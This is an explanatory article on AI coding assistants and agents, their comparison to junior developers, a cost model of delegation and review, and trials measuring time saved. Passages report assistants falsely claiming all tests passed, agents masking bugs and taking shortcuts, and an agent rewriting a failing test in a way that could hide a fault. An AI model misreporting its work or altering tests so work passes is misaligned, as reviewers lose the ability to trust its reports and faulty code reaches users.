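# AI coding assistants as junior developers: where they save time and where their output needs checking

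## What a coding assistant does, and the comparison with a junior developer

An AI coding assistant is a program that writes, changes or tests code at a developer's request. It relies on a language model, a statistical program trained on very large amounts of text and code to predict how a given text is likely to continue. Some assistants, called completion tools, propose the next lines while the developer types. Others, called coding agents, take on a whole task, such as fixing a reported bug. They edit the files, run tests and return a finished change.

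Developers often compare these assistants to a junior developer, who is quick on routine tasks and whose code a more experienced colleague reads before the team uses it. The comparison suggests what to delegate and how closely to check it, but part of that advice is now out of date for agents.

### Completion tools

GitHub Copilot brought code completion to a wide audience. GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts shared code, offered it as a preview in 2021. According to Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Copilot 'AI Pair Programmer' Now Generally Available at $10/Month* (2022), the general release followed in June 2022 as an extension to common code editors that used a model from OpenAI.

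The extension produces a suggestion by sending the model the code around the cursor, sometimes with pieces of other open files. The model works in tokens, which are short pieces of words or symbols, and computes the probability that each available token comes next. The tool picks a likely one, appends it and repeats the calculation until it has a line or a block. The editor shows the result in grey, and the developer presses a key to accept it or keeps typing to reject it.

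This procedure doesn't run the code. Suppose a developer types the first line of a function, `is_weekend(day)`. The assistant may well suggest comparing `day` with "Saturday" and "Sunday", because a lot of published code does that. If this program stores days as numbers from 0 to 6, the suggested function looks right but never recognises a weekend. To catch the mistake, the developer has to read two lines and know how the program stores days.

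### Coding agents

An agent is the same kind of model run in a loop by a second program, called a scaffold, which also gives it tools. The scaffold sends the model the task, and the model outputs an action, such as searching the codebase for a word, opening a file, replacing some lines or running a command. The scaffold carries out the action, adds the result to the text and sends everything back for the next step. When a test fails, the error message is added to the text from which the model predicts its next action, which lets the agent revise its own work. The loop ends when the model outputs a final answer or the session reaches a limit on time or text.

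GitHub (2025) released a Copilot agent of this kind as a public preview on 19 May 2025. OpenAI's Codex had also become such an agent. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Codex Team*, an interview with its developers, the hosts contrast the Codex of 2021, which completed lines of code, with a successor that completes whole tasks in the background. Developers' habits changed more slowly than the products did. In *Some thoughts on LLMs and Software Development*, published in August 2025, the software author Martin Fowler (2025) still judged most use of language models in programming to be "fancy auto-complete", although the people he knew who got the most value from the models let them read and edit files directly. The share of GitHub projects with agent activity more than doubled between late 2025 and June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026).

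The same study covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four rounds of prompt and response, and each prompt led to around ten actions by the agent, occasionally more than a hundred. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only about 20% of those about how to do it. These percentages are rough because a model classified the decisions from the transcripts. The split matters for checking because the person who set the task did not make most of the choices in the code and may first see them when reading it.

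### One change from request to merge

Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of 50 euros or more, but charges a customer who spent exactly 50 euros for delivery. An employee describes the fault in an issue, an entry in the project's list of things to fix, and assigns it to an agent. The next steps follow GitHub's description of its Copilot agent.

The agent starts a virtual machine, an isolated computer in a data centre, copies the codebase onto it and searches for the delivery rule. It finds the condition `total > 50` and changes it to `total >= 50`. Then it runs the test suite, a set of programs that run the shop's code and check that it does what it should. One old test fails because it checks for a delivery charge at exactly 50 euros. The agent can undo its edit or rewrite the test, and here the issue justifies rewriting the test. In another case, the same step would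 hide a real fault, so an experienced reviewer looks closely at any test that an agent has changed.

While it works, the agent saves its edits to a draft pull request, a proposed change to the shared codebase, along with a log of its steps. When it finishes, it tags the employee for code review, in which a person, sometimes helped by another program, examines the change before it goes in. A maintainer, who is responsible for the codebase, decides whether to accept it. In this example, the maintainer remembers that the shop's mobile app has its own copy of the delivery rule. That copy still uses `total > 50`, and no test covers it, so every test passed even though half the customers would still have paid for delivery. The maintainer leaves a comment, the agent corrects the second copy, and the maintainer merges the change into the shared codebase.

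The missed copy is a common enough fault that Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, tests for it. Its benchmark *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which experienced maintainers helped build, grades agents partly on whether, when told of a bug in one place, they also fix it in a parallel place. The first version of the delivery change passed its tests but was not mergeable (good enough for a maintainer to accept). The minutes the maintainer spent finding this out count as time spent checking the change.

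GitHub also restricts its agent by default. The agent can write only to branches (separate working copies of the code) that it created, and it can access only a list of trusted internet addresses. The project's automated builds and tests do not run on the agent's changes until a person allows them, and the person who asked for the pull request cannot approve it.

### What agents can do in late 2026

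When GitHub launched the Copilot agent in 2025, it recommended the agent for tasks of low to medium complexity in well-tested codebases. The range of suitable tasks has widened a great deal since. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks this growth with a measure it calls the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its test tasks and records how long they take. METR then fits a curve that gives an agent's chance of success for each length of task. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. It measures how hard a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent takes. METR finds that agents are several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they write code in one go and look fewer things up.

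At the start of 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that its successor, Opus 4.6, reached about twelve hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to test it. METR then added much longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more are within reach of current agents.

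These are mostly tidy tasks, though. METR's original suite consists of self-contained, well-specified problems that a program can score, and METR advises reading its hours as the time needed by a new hire or freelancer who does not know the project. Someone who has worked on the code for years would often be quicker. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. According to Faisal, OpenAI reported in the same week that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original suite. Faisal also relays a calculation by the investor Ramez Naam, based on internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published. Naam found that the horizon on real work at an 80% success rate is about nine minutes for Google and sixteen for OpenAI, while METR's chart would suggest horizons 33 and 41 times as long. The exact multiples deserve little weight because they come from one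 person's adjustment of company data, but the gap is consistent with METR's own finding that agents do worse on messier work.

One likely cause is how companies train the models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes much of the progress in coding to reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. It works best where a program can check the result, for example by running tests. It is harder to apply to questions such as whether a design will still make sense in two years. Consistent with this, Cognition reports from its experience with Devin that models have trouble inferring what the user intends, following unwritten constraints, and foreseeing the long-term consequences of a change.

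### Who made the comparison, and what they meant

People who compare an assistant to a junior developer or an intern have meant two things, often without separating them. The first is that its work needs supervision. In *Reviewing AI Code Is Not A Viable Argument*, the developer Thomas Depierre (2026) describes the version that circulates among programmers, who say the assistant is like an enthusiastic intern whose work should all be reviewed because any of it may contain mistakes. Birgitta Böckeler of the consultancy Thoughtworks gives similar advice in Crnjanski's *Treat Your AI Assistant Like an Overconfident Junior Developer*. An analyst at the firm RedMonk found that experienced developers mostly saw "an endlessly enthusiastic savant intern" who needed their direction, while vendors were marketing the same tools as experts.

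Company executives have tended to use the other meaning, which concerns ability. In *Three Observations* (February 2025), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked readers to picture a software agent as a "real-but-relatively-junior virtual coworker". He expected it eventually to do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience could do, on tasks of up to a couple of days, under a lot of supervision, and asked readers to imagine a million of them. In *Devin's 2025 Performance Review*, Cognition reported that Devin did best on tasks that had clear requirements and a checkable outcome and would take a junior engineer four to eight hours. Cognition rated it "senior-level at codebase understanding but junior at execution".

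The label soon rose from junior to senior. At an OpenAI event in October 2025, the head of the Codex team announced that "Codex is now a senior engineer", as the investor Tomasz Tunguz reported in *OpenAI calls Codex a senior engineer* (2025). Tunguz supported the claim with OpenAI figures showing that 92% of the company's technical staff used Codex daily and that they produced 70% more pull requests a week. These figures measure use and output, but they are weak evidence of the seniority that matters to a maintainer, which is how much of a colleague's work the maintainer can accept on a light reading.

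### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The comparison is a sound guide to delegation. A sensible manager gives a new developer a bounded task, specifies the result and has someone review it, and agents do well under the same arrangement. Kretz and Steinhagen (2026), two scientists at a German particle accelerator laboratory who use coding assistants, sharply criticize the phrase in *Your AI Coding Assistant Is Not a "Junior Developer"*. They still concede that assistants, like juniors, produce work of varying quality that benefits from review and good engineering practice.

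The comparison with a junior developer is much less accurate as a description of the worker. No junior developer has an agent's breadth of knowledge. Cognition's customers used Devin to document codebases of up to five million lines of COBOL, a programming language from 1959 that few newcomers learn. An agent can also produce as much code in an hour or two as a junior writes in a day. People still review that code at human speed, so review takes up a larger share of the total time.

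An assistant's failures are also harder to predict than a person's. With a person, success on one two-hour task is decent evidence about the next. METR looked at how GPT-5, a model from 2025, did on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a task's length was little help in predicting which group it belonged to. The code itself is also less help to reviewers. A developer at the consultancy 8th Light warns that the clarity of an agent's output can be "deceptively reassuring", and thinks the advice to review it like a junior's work overlooks real differences between the two.

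Correcting an assistant also differs from correcting a junior developer. A junior who learns in one review that the shop always rounds prices down will usually remember it. An agent's model does not change between sessions, and it no longer receives the correction once the session ends. A team can partly fix this by writing the rule into an instruction file, which GitHub's agent reads along with the task, but someone has to notice that the rule needs to be written down. Coaching an agent in the middle of a task may even make the results worse. Cognition found that Devin usually did worse when users kept adding requirements after it had started, and named this as a difference from human juniors.

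A coding assistant's report on its own work can be wrong. In August 2025, Fowler saw "decent reason" in the comparison with a junior colleague, but had repeatedly been told by an assistant that all tests passed, then run them and found failures. Fowler wondered how long a human engineer could do that before HR stepped in. A team can easily guard against this by running the tests on a separate machine and ignoring the agent's summary. Jarkko Sakkinen, a Linux kernel developer, has never met a junior who masked bugs and took shortcuts as often as coding agents do. Someone replied that they had never met any other kind of junior, and anecdotes can't settle which of them is right.

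A junior developer is accountable to colleagues and an employer for bad work, but an agent is accountable to nobody. Kretz and Steinhagen point out that the person who operates the agent remains responsible for its work.

Kretz and Steinhagen also object that the phrase itself does harm. People give junior colleagues patience and the benefit of the doubt, and research on automation in aviation and process control has found that operators who over-trust a partly reliable system stop monitoring it. Yet the programmers Depierre describes draw the opposite lesson, that every line of an intern's code needs to be read. Kretz and Steinhagen do not measure how the label affects reviewers, and this part of their case rests on analogy.

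As human developers take on larger tasks, colleagues learn how reliable they are and check them less. "Junior level" no longer describes the size of task that agents can complete, which has grown from a few lines to something like a week's work, but the reasons for checking their work remain. According to Fowler (2026) in *Fragments*, the first finding of an industry retreat that Thoughtworks reported on in July 2026 was that verification has replaced writing code as the bottleneck. Depierre goes further and argues that reviewing everything an unreliable helper writes can never be worth the effort. If that is even partly right, a team that uses agents heavily has to choose which changes a person will review.

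## How to calculate whether delegating a task saves time

Delegating a task to a coding assistant saves time only if specifying the task, waiting for the result, checking it and fixing any faults together take less time than writing the code by hand. A developer can estimate the time for each of these four steps and add them up. The total often depends more on how long the checking takes than on how fast the assistant writes.

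### The time account of one task

The calculation uses eight quantities. The values in the table are invented round numbers, and all times are minutes of somebody's work.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| H | Time to do the task by hand | 60 |
| s | Time to specify the task for the assistant | 5 |
| w | Waiting time that the developer cannot use for other work | 5 |
| c | Time to check the output | 10 |
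| p | Chance that the output is acceptable | 0.8 |
| d | Chance that checking catches a fault, if there is one | 1 or 0.7 |
| r | Time to repair a fault that checking catches | 60 |
| K | Later cost of an escaped defect (a fault that checking misses) | 600 |

The developer spends s + w + c on every task. There is also a chance of 1 − p that the output has a fault. Checking catches the fault with a chance of d, and someone then spends r repairing it. Otherwise the fault reaches the merged code and costs K. The expected time, which is the average over many similar tasks, is therefore:

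Assisted time = s + w + c + (1 − p) × [d × r + (1 − d) × K]

With the values in the table, a task takes 20 minutes if the output is good, 80 if checking catches a fault and 620 if checking misses it. In the online shop example, K would cover finding the second copy of the delivery rule after customers complained, correcting it and refunding everyone the shop had overcharged.

The waiting time w is usually shorter than the agent's run. Some developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) had agents that ran for 15 to 25 minutes, but a developer who answers email during the run loses little of that time. METR (2026) found that this makes the time hard to measure, because some developers in its trials who had worked on something unrelated while the agent ran struggled to report how long a task took.

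*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks from 44 occupations, used a simpler version of the formula. It added the model's working time, an expert's review time and, if the model's version did not beat the expert's, the time to redo the task by hand. The tasks took experts 404 minutes on average, and reviewing the model's version took 109 minutes. GPT-5 worked 90 times as fast as the experts, but including review and redoing reduced the speedup to 1.12 times. GPT-4o worked 327 times as fast, but its work beat the experts' so rarely that using it would have slowed them down.

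That version assumes that review catches every fault and, as the paper acknowledges, leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. The terms d and K cover these cases. Even with a perfect model, the speedup can't exceed H / (s + w + c), which is 3 in the example, because the developer still has to specify the task, wait and check the output. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) puts this limit at about 3.6 for GPT-5 on the *GDPval* tasks.

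### How imperfect checking changes the answer

If checking catches every fault, d is 1 and the assisted time is 5 + 5 + 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 32 minutes. Delegating then saves 28 of the original 60 minutes.

If checking catches only 70% of faults and each missed fault adds ten hours of work, the part in brackets becomes 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 600 = 222 minutes. A fifth of that is 44.4, so the assisted time is 64.4 minutes and delegating no longer saves time.

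The developer may not notice, because repairs are rarer when checking misses faults, and the time up to the merge falls from 32 minutes to 28.4. The other 36 minutes come later, and often somebody else spends them. Lijo distinguishes two views of saved time. The "stopwatch view" covers only the time until the worker hands over the result, so on this view a developer can always save time by checking less. The "ledger view" also includes the time that errors take up afterwards.

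The comparison still understates the time the task takes by hand, because people also write faulty code. If 2% of handwritten changes let a defect through, the expected time by hand is 60 + 0.02 × 600 = 72 minutes, which makes delegating faster again, by 7.6 minutes. H should also include the time a colleague would spend reviewing the handwritten version.

Few teams know K precisely, so it helps to calculate the value above which delegating no longer saves time. Lijo calls this the break-even defect cost, and it equals the minutes saved before the merge divided by the extra defects per task. Here the assistant saves 31.6 minutes, but 6 defects per hundred tasks get through instead of 2, so the break-even is 31.6 / 0.04 = 790 minutes. Delegating saves time if a typical defect takes up less than about 13 hours of the team's time. A wrong label on an internal page will take far less than that,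 but a fault in a payment system may take far more.

### The break-even chance of success

A developer can also ask how reliable the assistant has to be. With perfect checking, delegation breaks even when s + w + c + (1 − p) × r = H. Solving for p gives:

Break-even p = 1 − (H − s − w − c) / r

In the first example, the break-even success rate is 1 − 40/60, or one third. The assistant can fail on almost two tasks in three and still save time, because each success saves 40 minutes and each failure wastes only 20.

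An expert working in familiar code might do the same task in 30 minutes. Specifying it might take 8, since the expert has to write down conventions they would otherwise follow without thinking. Waiting might take 4 and checking 12, because the expert knows of more things that could be wrong. Delegating then takes 24 minutes, which saves 6 if the output is right. If a failure means redoing the work in 30 minutes, the break-even success rate is 1 − 6/30 = 0.8. At p = 0.8, the assistant therefore saves this expert no time, though it saves a newcomer 28 minutes. If specifying, waiting and checking together take longer than doing the task by hand, the break-even rises above 1 and no assistant is reliable enough to save time.

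When checking misses some faults, the average time lost per fault, d × r + (1 − d) × K, replaces r. In the first example, that raises the break-even value from one third to 0.82, or to 0.77 if 2% of handwritten code is also defective. A missed fault takes up ten times as much time as a repair, so weaker checking requires a much better assistant. Whether current assistants reach such values depends heavily on the task and the maintainer's standards.

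Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) derived a similar threshold for code-completion tools in *When to Show a Suggestion?*. A suggestion is worth showing only if the probability that the programmer accepts it exceeds the time spent waiting for and verifying it, divided by the writing time it would save. Their best model explained only 13% of the variation in verification time, so they predicted acceptance instead of applying the rule directly. On records from 535 programmers, this method could have hidden a quarter of Copilot's suggestions, 95% of which the programmers had rejected. A developer deciding whether to delegate would also find the rule hard to apply, because c is hard to know before seeing the output.

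### How many faults get through

The same quantities give the share of accepted changes that are faulty. Assume that the reviewer never rejects a good change. Of 100 changes with p = 0.8, the reviewer accepts all 80 good ones. If d is 0.7, the reviewer also accepts 6 of the 20 faulty ones. In general:

Faulty share of accepted changes = (1 − p)(1 − d) / [p + (1 − p)(1 − d)]

Here that is 6 out of 86, or about 7%.

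Suppose the team now produces three times as many changes with the same reviewers, who read faster and catch only half the faults. Of 300 changes, 60 are faulty and 30 of those escape review, five times the earlier 6, so 11% of accepted changes are now faulty. Counting ten hours for each escaped defect, a task takes 86 minutes on average, compared with 72 by hand. Even if the hurried reviews took no time, the average would be 76.

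Longer reviews can save time overall. Lijo models checking as a search in which each additional minute has the same chance of finding a remaining fault. A reviewer who catches 70% of faults in ten minutes would then catch 70% of the rest in the next ten, for a total of 91%. Doubling the review time, c, to 20 minutes would cut the assisted time from 64.4 minutes to 51.7. Under these assumptions, the best review length is about 21 minutes, after which another minute of review saves less than a minute elsewhere.

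In this model, if p rises from 0.8 to 0.95, the best checking time falls from 21 minutes to about 10, but the rate of escaped defects stays at about 1.5% of changes. A better assistant therefore saves time without reducing escaped defects, until it is so reliable that checking is no longer worthwhile. The exact figures depend on the assumption about search, which may not fit real code review because reviewers can't find some faults without the relevant knowledge.

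Lijo also shows that people who overestimate an assistant check less, finish sooner and let more faults through, regardless of how the chance of finding a fault grows with checking time. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer checking short financial briefs, 30% of which contained an error. When the prompt gave the true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When it gave the rate as 3%, the reviewer checked nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the 40 went out with a wrong figure. The test used a single model whose prompt stated the cost of errors, so it supports the reasoning but doesn't show how large the effect would be for human reviewers.

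### How programmers spent their time with Copilot

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) made an early measurement of the time that delegating takes. They asked 21 programmers at Microsoft to each do one of eight short coding tasks with the August 2022 version of GitHub Copilot, which was then a completion tool. Right afterwards, the participants watched a recording of their screen and labelled each stretch with one of twelve activities, such as writing new code or waiting for a suggestion, for a total of 3,137 labels.

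Verifying suggestions took the most time, at 22.4% of the average session. Writing new functionality took 14%, and waiting for suggestions took 4.2%. All activities specific to Copilot, including writing prompts and editing its suggestions, took just over half the session. Programmers did much of the verifying after accepting a suggestion. When they accepted one intending to check it later, they spent an average of about 15 seconds checking it, but measuring only the time before acceptance would have given about 3 seconds.

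These shares show that c was already large with a tool that proposed a few lines at a time. H is unknown because nobody did the tasks without Copilot, so the shares don't establish whether it saved time. Eleven of the 21 participants had never used Copilot, which may have made them slower or more careful than regular users.

With agents, some of this time has moved from reading suggestions to watching the agent work. *Beyond the Prompt* (Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen, 2026) recorded ten experienced developers in March 2026 as they used Copilot's agent to add features to an unfamiliar application. It sorted them into four groups by how many tests they passed and how well they could explain their code. Depending on the group, developers spent 11% to 38% of the session monitoring the agent and 11% to 18% writing prompts. Two of the groups had only one member, so the ranges mostly show how much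 individuals differ. The developers who watched most might have been able to spend some of that time on something else, which would have lowered their w.

### Writing code is only part of the job

An assistant can save a lot of time on each coding task but only a little of the working week. If writing code takes a third of a developer's time and an assistant halves that time, the developer saves one sixth of the week, or about 17%. Even if the assistant cut coding time to nothing, the saving would be one third. Speeding up one part of a process cannot save more time than that part took, a limit computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

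A third is a reasonable round figure for the share of the week developers spend writing code, though estimates vary with what counts as writing. The 21 developers in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) reported spending 29% of a normal week writing code, 17% in meetings, 14% debugging and 10% running tests. In *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in 2024, coding new features took only about 11% of the week, slightly less than meetings and communication. That survey listed sixteen activities and counted refactoring (restructuring existing code) and writing tests separately.

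Agents raise the limit on time saved because they also debug and run tests. In the smaller survey, writing, debugging and testing together made up 53% of the week, so halving the time spent on all three would save 27% of the week. Reviewing may use up part of that saving. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice, and 82% reported spending less time writing code by the second survey. Reviewing was the only one of the six development tasks covered for which the average answer did not indicate a saving.

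The largest study of this limit, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted completion tools and both local and remote agents made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes). They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases (versions for users). The paper attributes the smaller gains at later stages to the human work that remains between writing code and releasing it, such as review. The exact percentages are uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools, and the data leave out most software that companies build for internal use. The pattern is what one would expect if AI had sped up some stages of the work much more than others.

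### What the calculation leaves out

The formula treats each task separately, but a developer can run several agents at once. Waiting then wastes almost no time, and the developer's attention limits how many tasks get done. In the first example with perfect checking, each task still needs 5 minutes to specify, 10 to check and an average of 12 to repair. At 27 minutes per task, one person could handle about two an hour, however many agents were running. The formula also leaves out the time spent switching between tasks.

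The calculation also assumes that somebody would have done the task by hand. METR (2026) analyzed its own staff's sessions with Claude Code and found that people used the agent for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building tools that were nice to have. An agent that builds such a tool in 20 minutes has not saved its user any time, although the tool may be worth having. The staff also tended to work on what they knew best, so using an average engineer's time for a task would overstate their H.

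The formula also leaves out learning. Someone who writes code by hand usually understands it afterwards, which makes the next change quicker. One developer in the study by Qiao and colleagues passed 112 of 136 tests with the agent's help but had hardly looked at the files and could not explain the solution. In delegation's favor, time spent writing a correction into the agent's instruction file counts as repair on one task but may raise p on many later ones.

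Finally, the formula adds up everyone's minutes as if one person spent them all. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker and an institution that can have different losses from a failure. A developer who merges a faulty change after too little checking saves time today, but a colleague on call may spend the ten hours. Developers who bear little of K have a reason to check less than their team would want.

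## What trials have measured about time saved

A developer who delegates a task never finds out how long it would have taken by hand (H in the time account), so for a single task that figure is always a guess. Randomized trials get around this by choosing at random which developers or tasks get an assistant. The two groups should then be alike on average, so the difference between their times estimates the assistant's effect. The results range from 56% less time with an assistant to 19% more.

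### Early trials with completion tools

The best-known result comes from *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), in which developers with GitHub Copilot finished a task 55.8% faster than those without it. The trial ran in May and June 2022 with 95 freelance programmers hired online. The task was to write a simple HTTP server in JavaScript, a program that reads a browser's request and returns the right file or error code. The researchers gave Copilot to 45 randomly chosen participants and timed everyone until their code first passed twelve tests, which participants could see but not change. Faster participants earned more, from $20 for the slowest to $160 for anyone who finished within half an hour.

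Thirty-five people in each group finished, taking an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without, a reduction of about 56%. The 95% confidence interval for that reduction, a range of effects that fits the data reasonably well, runs from 21% to 89%, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

The conditions also favored a large effect. Code was acceptable if it passed the twelve tests, so participants had little reason to spend time checking it, and nobody had to maintain it afterwards. The researchers, most of whom worked for Microsoft or GitHub, did not examine the quality of the code. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, the result of this short exercise became the most repeated productivity number in the literature, and every later study of a broader population found a smaller gain.

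In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analyzed experiments on developers doing their ordinary work. Three companies ran the experiments between September 2022 and December 2023 while deciding whether to adopt Copilot. Microsoft enrolled 1,746 developers, the consultancy Accenture 320, and an unnamed electronics manufacturer 3,054. Each company gave randomly chosen developers or teams access to Copilot before the others. The main outcome was the number of pull requests a developer completed per week.

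Many developers who had access to the tool did not use it. At Microsoft, only 8.5% signed up in the first two weeks, and reminder emails five months later raised the figure to 42.5%. Comparing developers with and without access would therefore understate the effect on those who used the tool, so the researchers scaled the difference up. For example, if access raises a group's output by 10% but only half the group uses the tool, the estimate for users is 20%.

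Across 4,867 developers, the combined estimate was 26% more completed tasks, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 46%. The interval is wide partly because scaling up the effect also scales up the noise, and partly because output varies so much. A Microsoft developer completed no pull requests in nearly two thirds of weeks. The journal version of *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* acknowledges that each experiment is noisy and that results vary between companies. Recent hires and people in junior roles appeared to gain more.

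If the developers worked the same hours as before, completing 26% more tasks means they spent about 21% less time per task. That is well under half the saving Peng and colleagues had measured with the same product.

### METR's trial of 2025

Counting pull requests can overstate the work done, because a developer with an assistant may split the same work into more of them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) compared six earlier studies and found that none had combined real tasks with an outcome fixed in advance. They then ran a trial for METR that did both.

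Sixteen developers each worked on an open-source project they knew well. On average, they had contributed to the project for five years, and it had more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real issues, such as bug reports and feature requests, and split up any that would take longer than about two hours. They forecast how long each issue would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on it.

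On tasks where AI was allowed, the developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Between February and June 2025 they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour, trained them in the basics of Cursor and had them record their screens. The developers reported their own working time, including time spent on changes a colleague asked for in code review. The reported times therefore include specifying the task, waiting for the AI, and checking and repairing its code before the merge.

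The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks with AI took 19% longer, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the AI group had slightly harder tasks by chance, judging by the developers' forecasts, and the 19% estimate is adjusted for that.

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists for forecasts, and on average they predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

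The developers' forecasts correlated fairly well with how long each task took (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). They could tell a long task from a short one, but they misjudged the difference the assistant made.

In the trial by Peng and colleagues, Copilot users underestimated their gain in productivity, putting it at 35%, which was lower than the measured gain. The group without Copilot also guessed 35% after watching a one-minute demonstration, so the users' estimate may have had little to do with their experience of the tool. Because people can underestimate as well as overestimate the time they save, subtracting a standard correction from their estimates would not make them reliable.

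### Why the developers were slower

METR examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown. It found evidence for five and against six, and could not decide on the other nine.

Over-optimism is one of the five. AI was optional, so developers who noticed it was slowing them down could have stopped using it, but these developers thought it was helping.

Familiarity with the code was another factor in the slowdown, which was larger on the kinds of tasks the developers already knew well, where an assistant had less to contribute. One developer who was using a version-control feature for the first time estimated that AI had saved three hours. Another thought an agent could never outdo the dedicated maintainer of a very specialized part of the code.

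The projects were also large and complex, and much of what the developers knew about them was unwritten. One developer said the model lacked the context that a particular line had to stay for the program to keep working with older data. The maintainer in the online shop example had the same kind of knowledge about the second copy of the delivery rule.

The last of the five explanations is unreliable output. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and one "wasted at least an hour" on a solution before discarding it and writing the code by hand. Three quarters read every line of AI-generated code, and more than half often had to make major changes to it. METR labelled screen recordings to see how developers spent their time. With AI, they spent a smaller share of it writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write prompts, wait for the model (4% of the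 time) and review and clean up its output (9%), and they were idle slightly more often.

METR found little support for several mundane explanations for the slowdown. Developers who used similar editors in both conditions were still 24% slower with AI, so an unfamiliar editor probably didn't cause it. Most developers used models that were among the best available at the time. Only three of 54 recordings showed someone using AI on a task where the rules forbade it.

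Developers may have been slower with AI because they did more on each task or were willing to trade some speed for ease, but neither explanation is settled. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they had AI, but a difference of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.16). Those who said their tasks had grown in scope were slowed down less than the others. Some developers found working with AI less tiring, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial.

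Lack of practice is harder to assess. AI slowed developers who had used Cursor before about as much as those who had not, and performance did not clearly improve over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. The only developer with more than 50 hours was faster with AI, but one person is too few to show whether that much practice makes the difference.

All these comparisons divide a small trial into smaller groups, and METR warned against relying on any one of them. The overall slowdown is better supported, because it persisted when METR changed the outcome measure and the statistical method. It applies to experts working in mature code with the tools of early 2025. METR thought that people starting small new projects or working in unfamiliar code might save a lot of time.

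### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when developers were starting to use agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The results, published in February 2026 (METR, 2026), cover 57 developers, 143 codebases and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, the estimated change in task time with AI was −18%, with an interval from −38% to +9%. For the 47 new developers, it was −4%, with an interval from −15% to +9%.

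A minus sign here means less time, so both groups were probably somewhat faster with AI, although both intervals include zero. METR's phrase "a speedup of -18%" is easy to misread as a slowdown. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, corrected posts that presented the figure as proof of an 18% productivity boost.

METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because a growing number of developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who expected the most from AI were the most likely to decline. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less incentive to work without AI.

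Developers who did take part withheld some of the tasks they expected AI to help with most. In surveys, 30% to 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand.

Suppose a developer has eight two-hour tasks on which AI saves 5%, and two tasks that each take 20 hours by hand and two hours with AI. AI reduces the total from 56 hours to about 19, a saving of 66%. If the developer submits only the eight short tasks, the trial measures a saving of 5%. METR notes that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing, which limits the bias, but in this example leaving out two of the ten tasks hides nearly all of the saving.

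Some participants also did not finish all the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were the slow ones, the average time without AI came out too short, which again makes AI look less useful than it was.

The recorded times were also less reliable for developers who ran several agents at once. Some developers told METR that they had done tasks to a different standard with AI, for instance with more or less documentation, so the work in the two groups of tasks was not always comparable.

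Developers may have withheld tasks in the first trial too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant described holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The 19% slowdown may therefore be somewhat overstated, though nobody has measured by how much. The same developer found a slowdown plausible for early 2025, but much less so with the models released a few months later.

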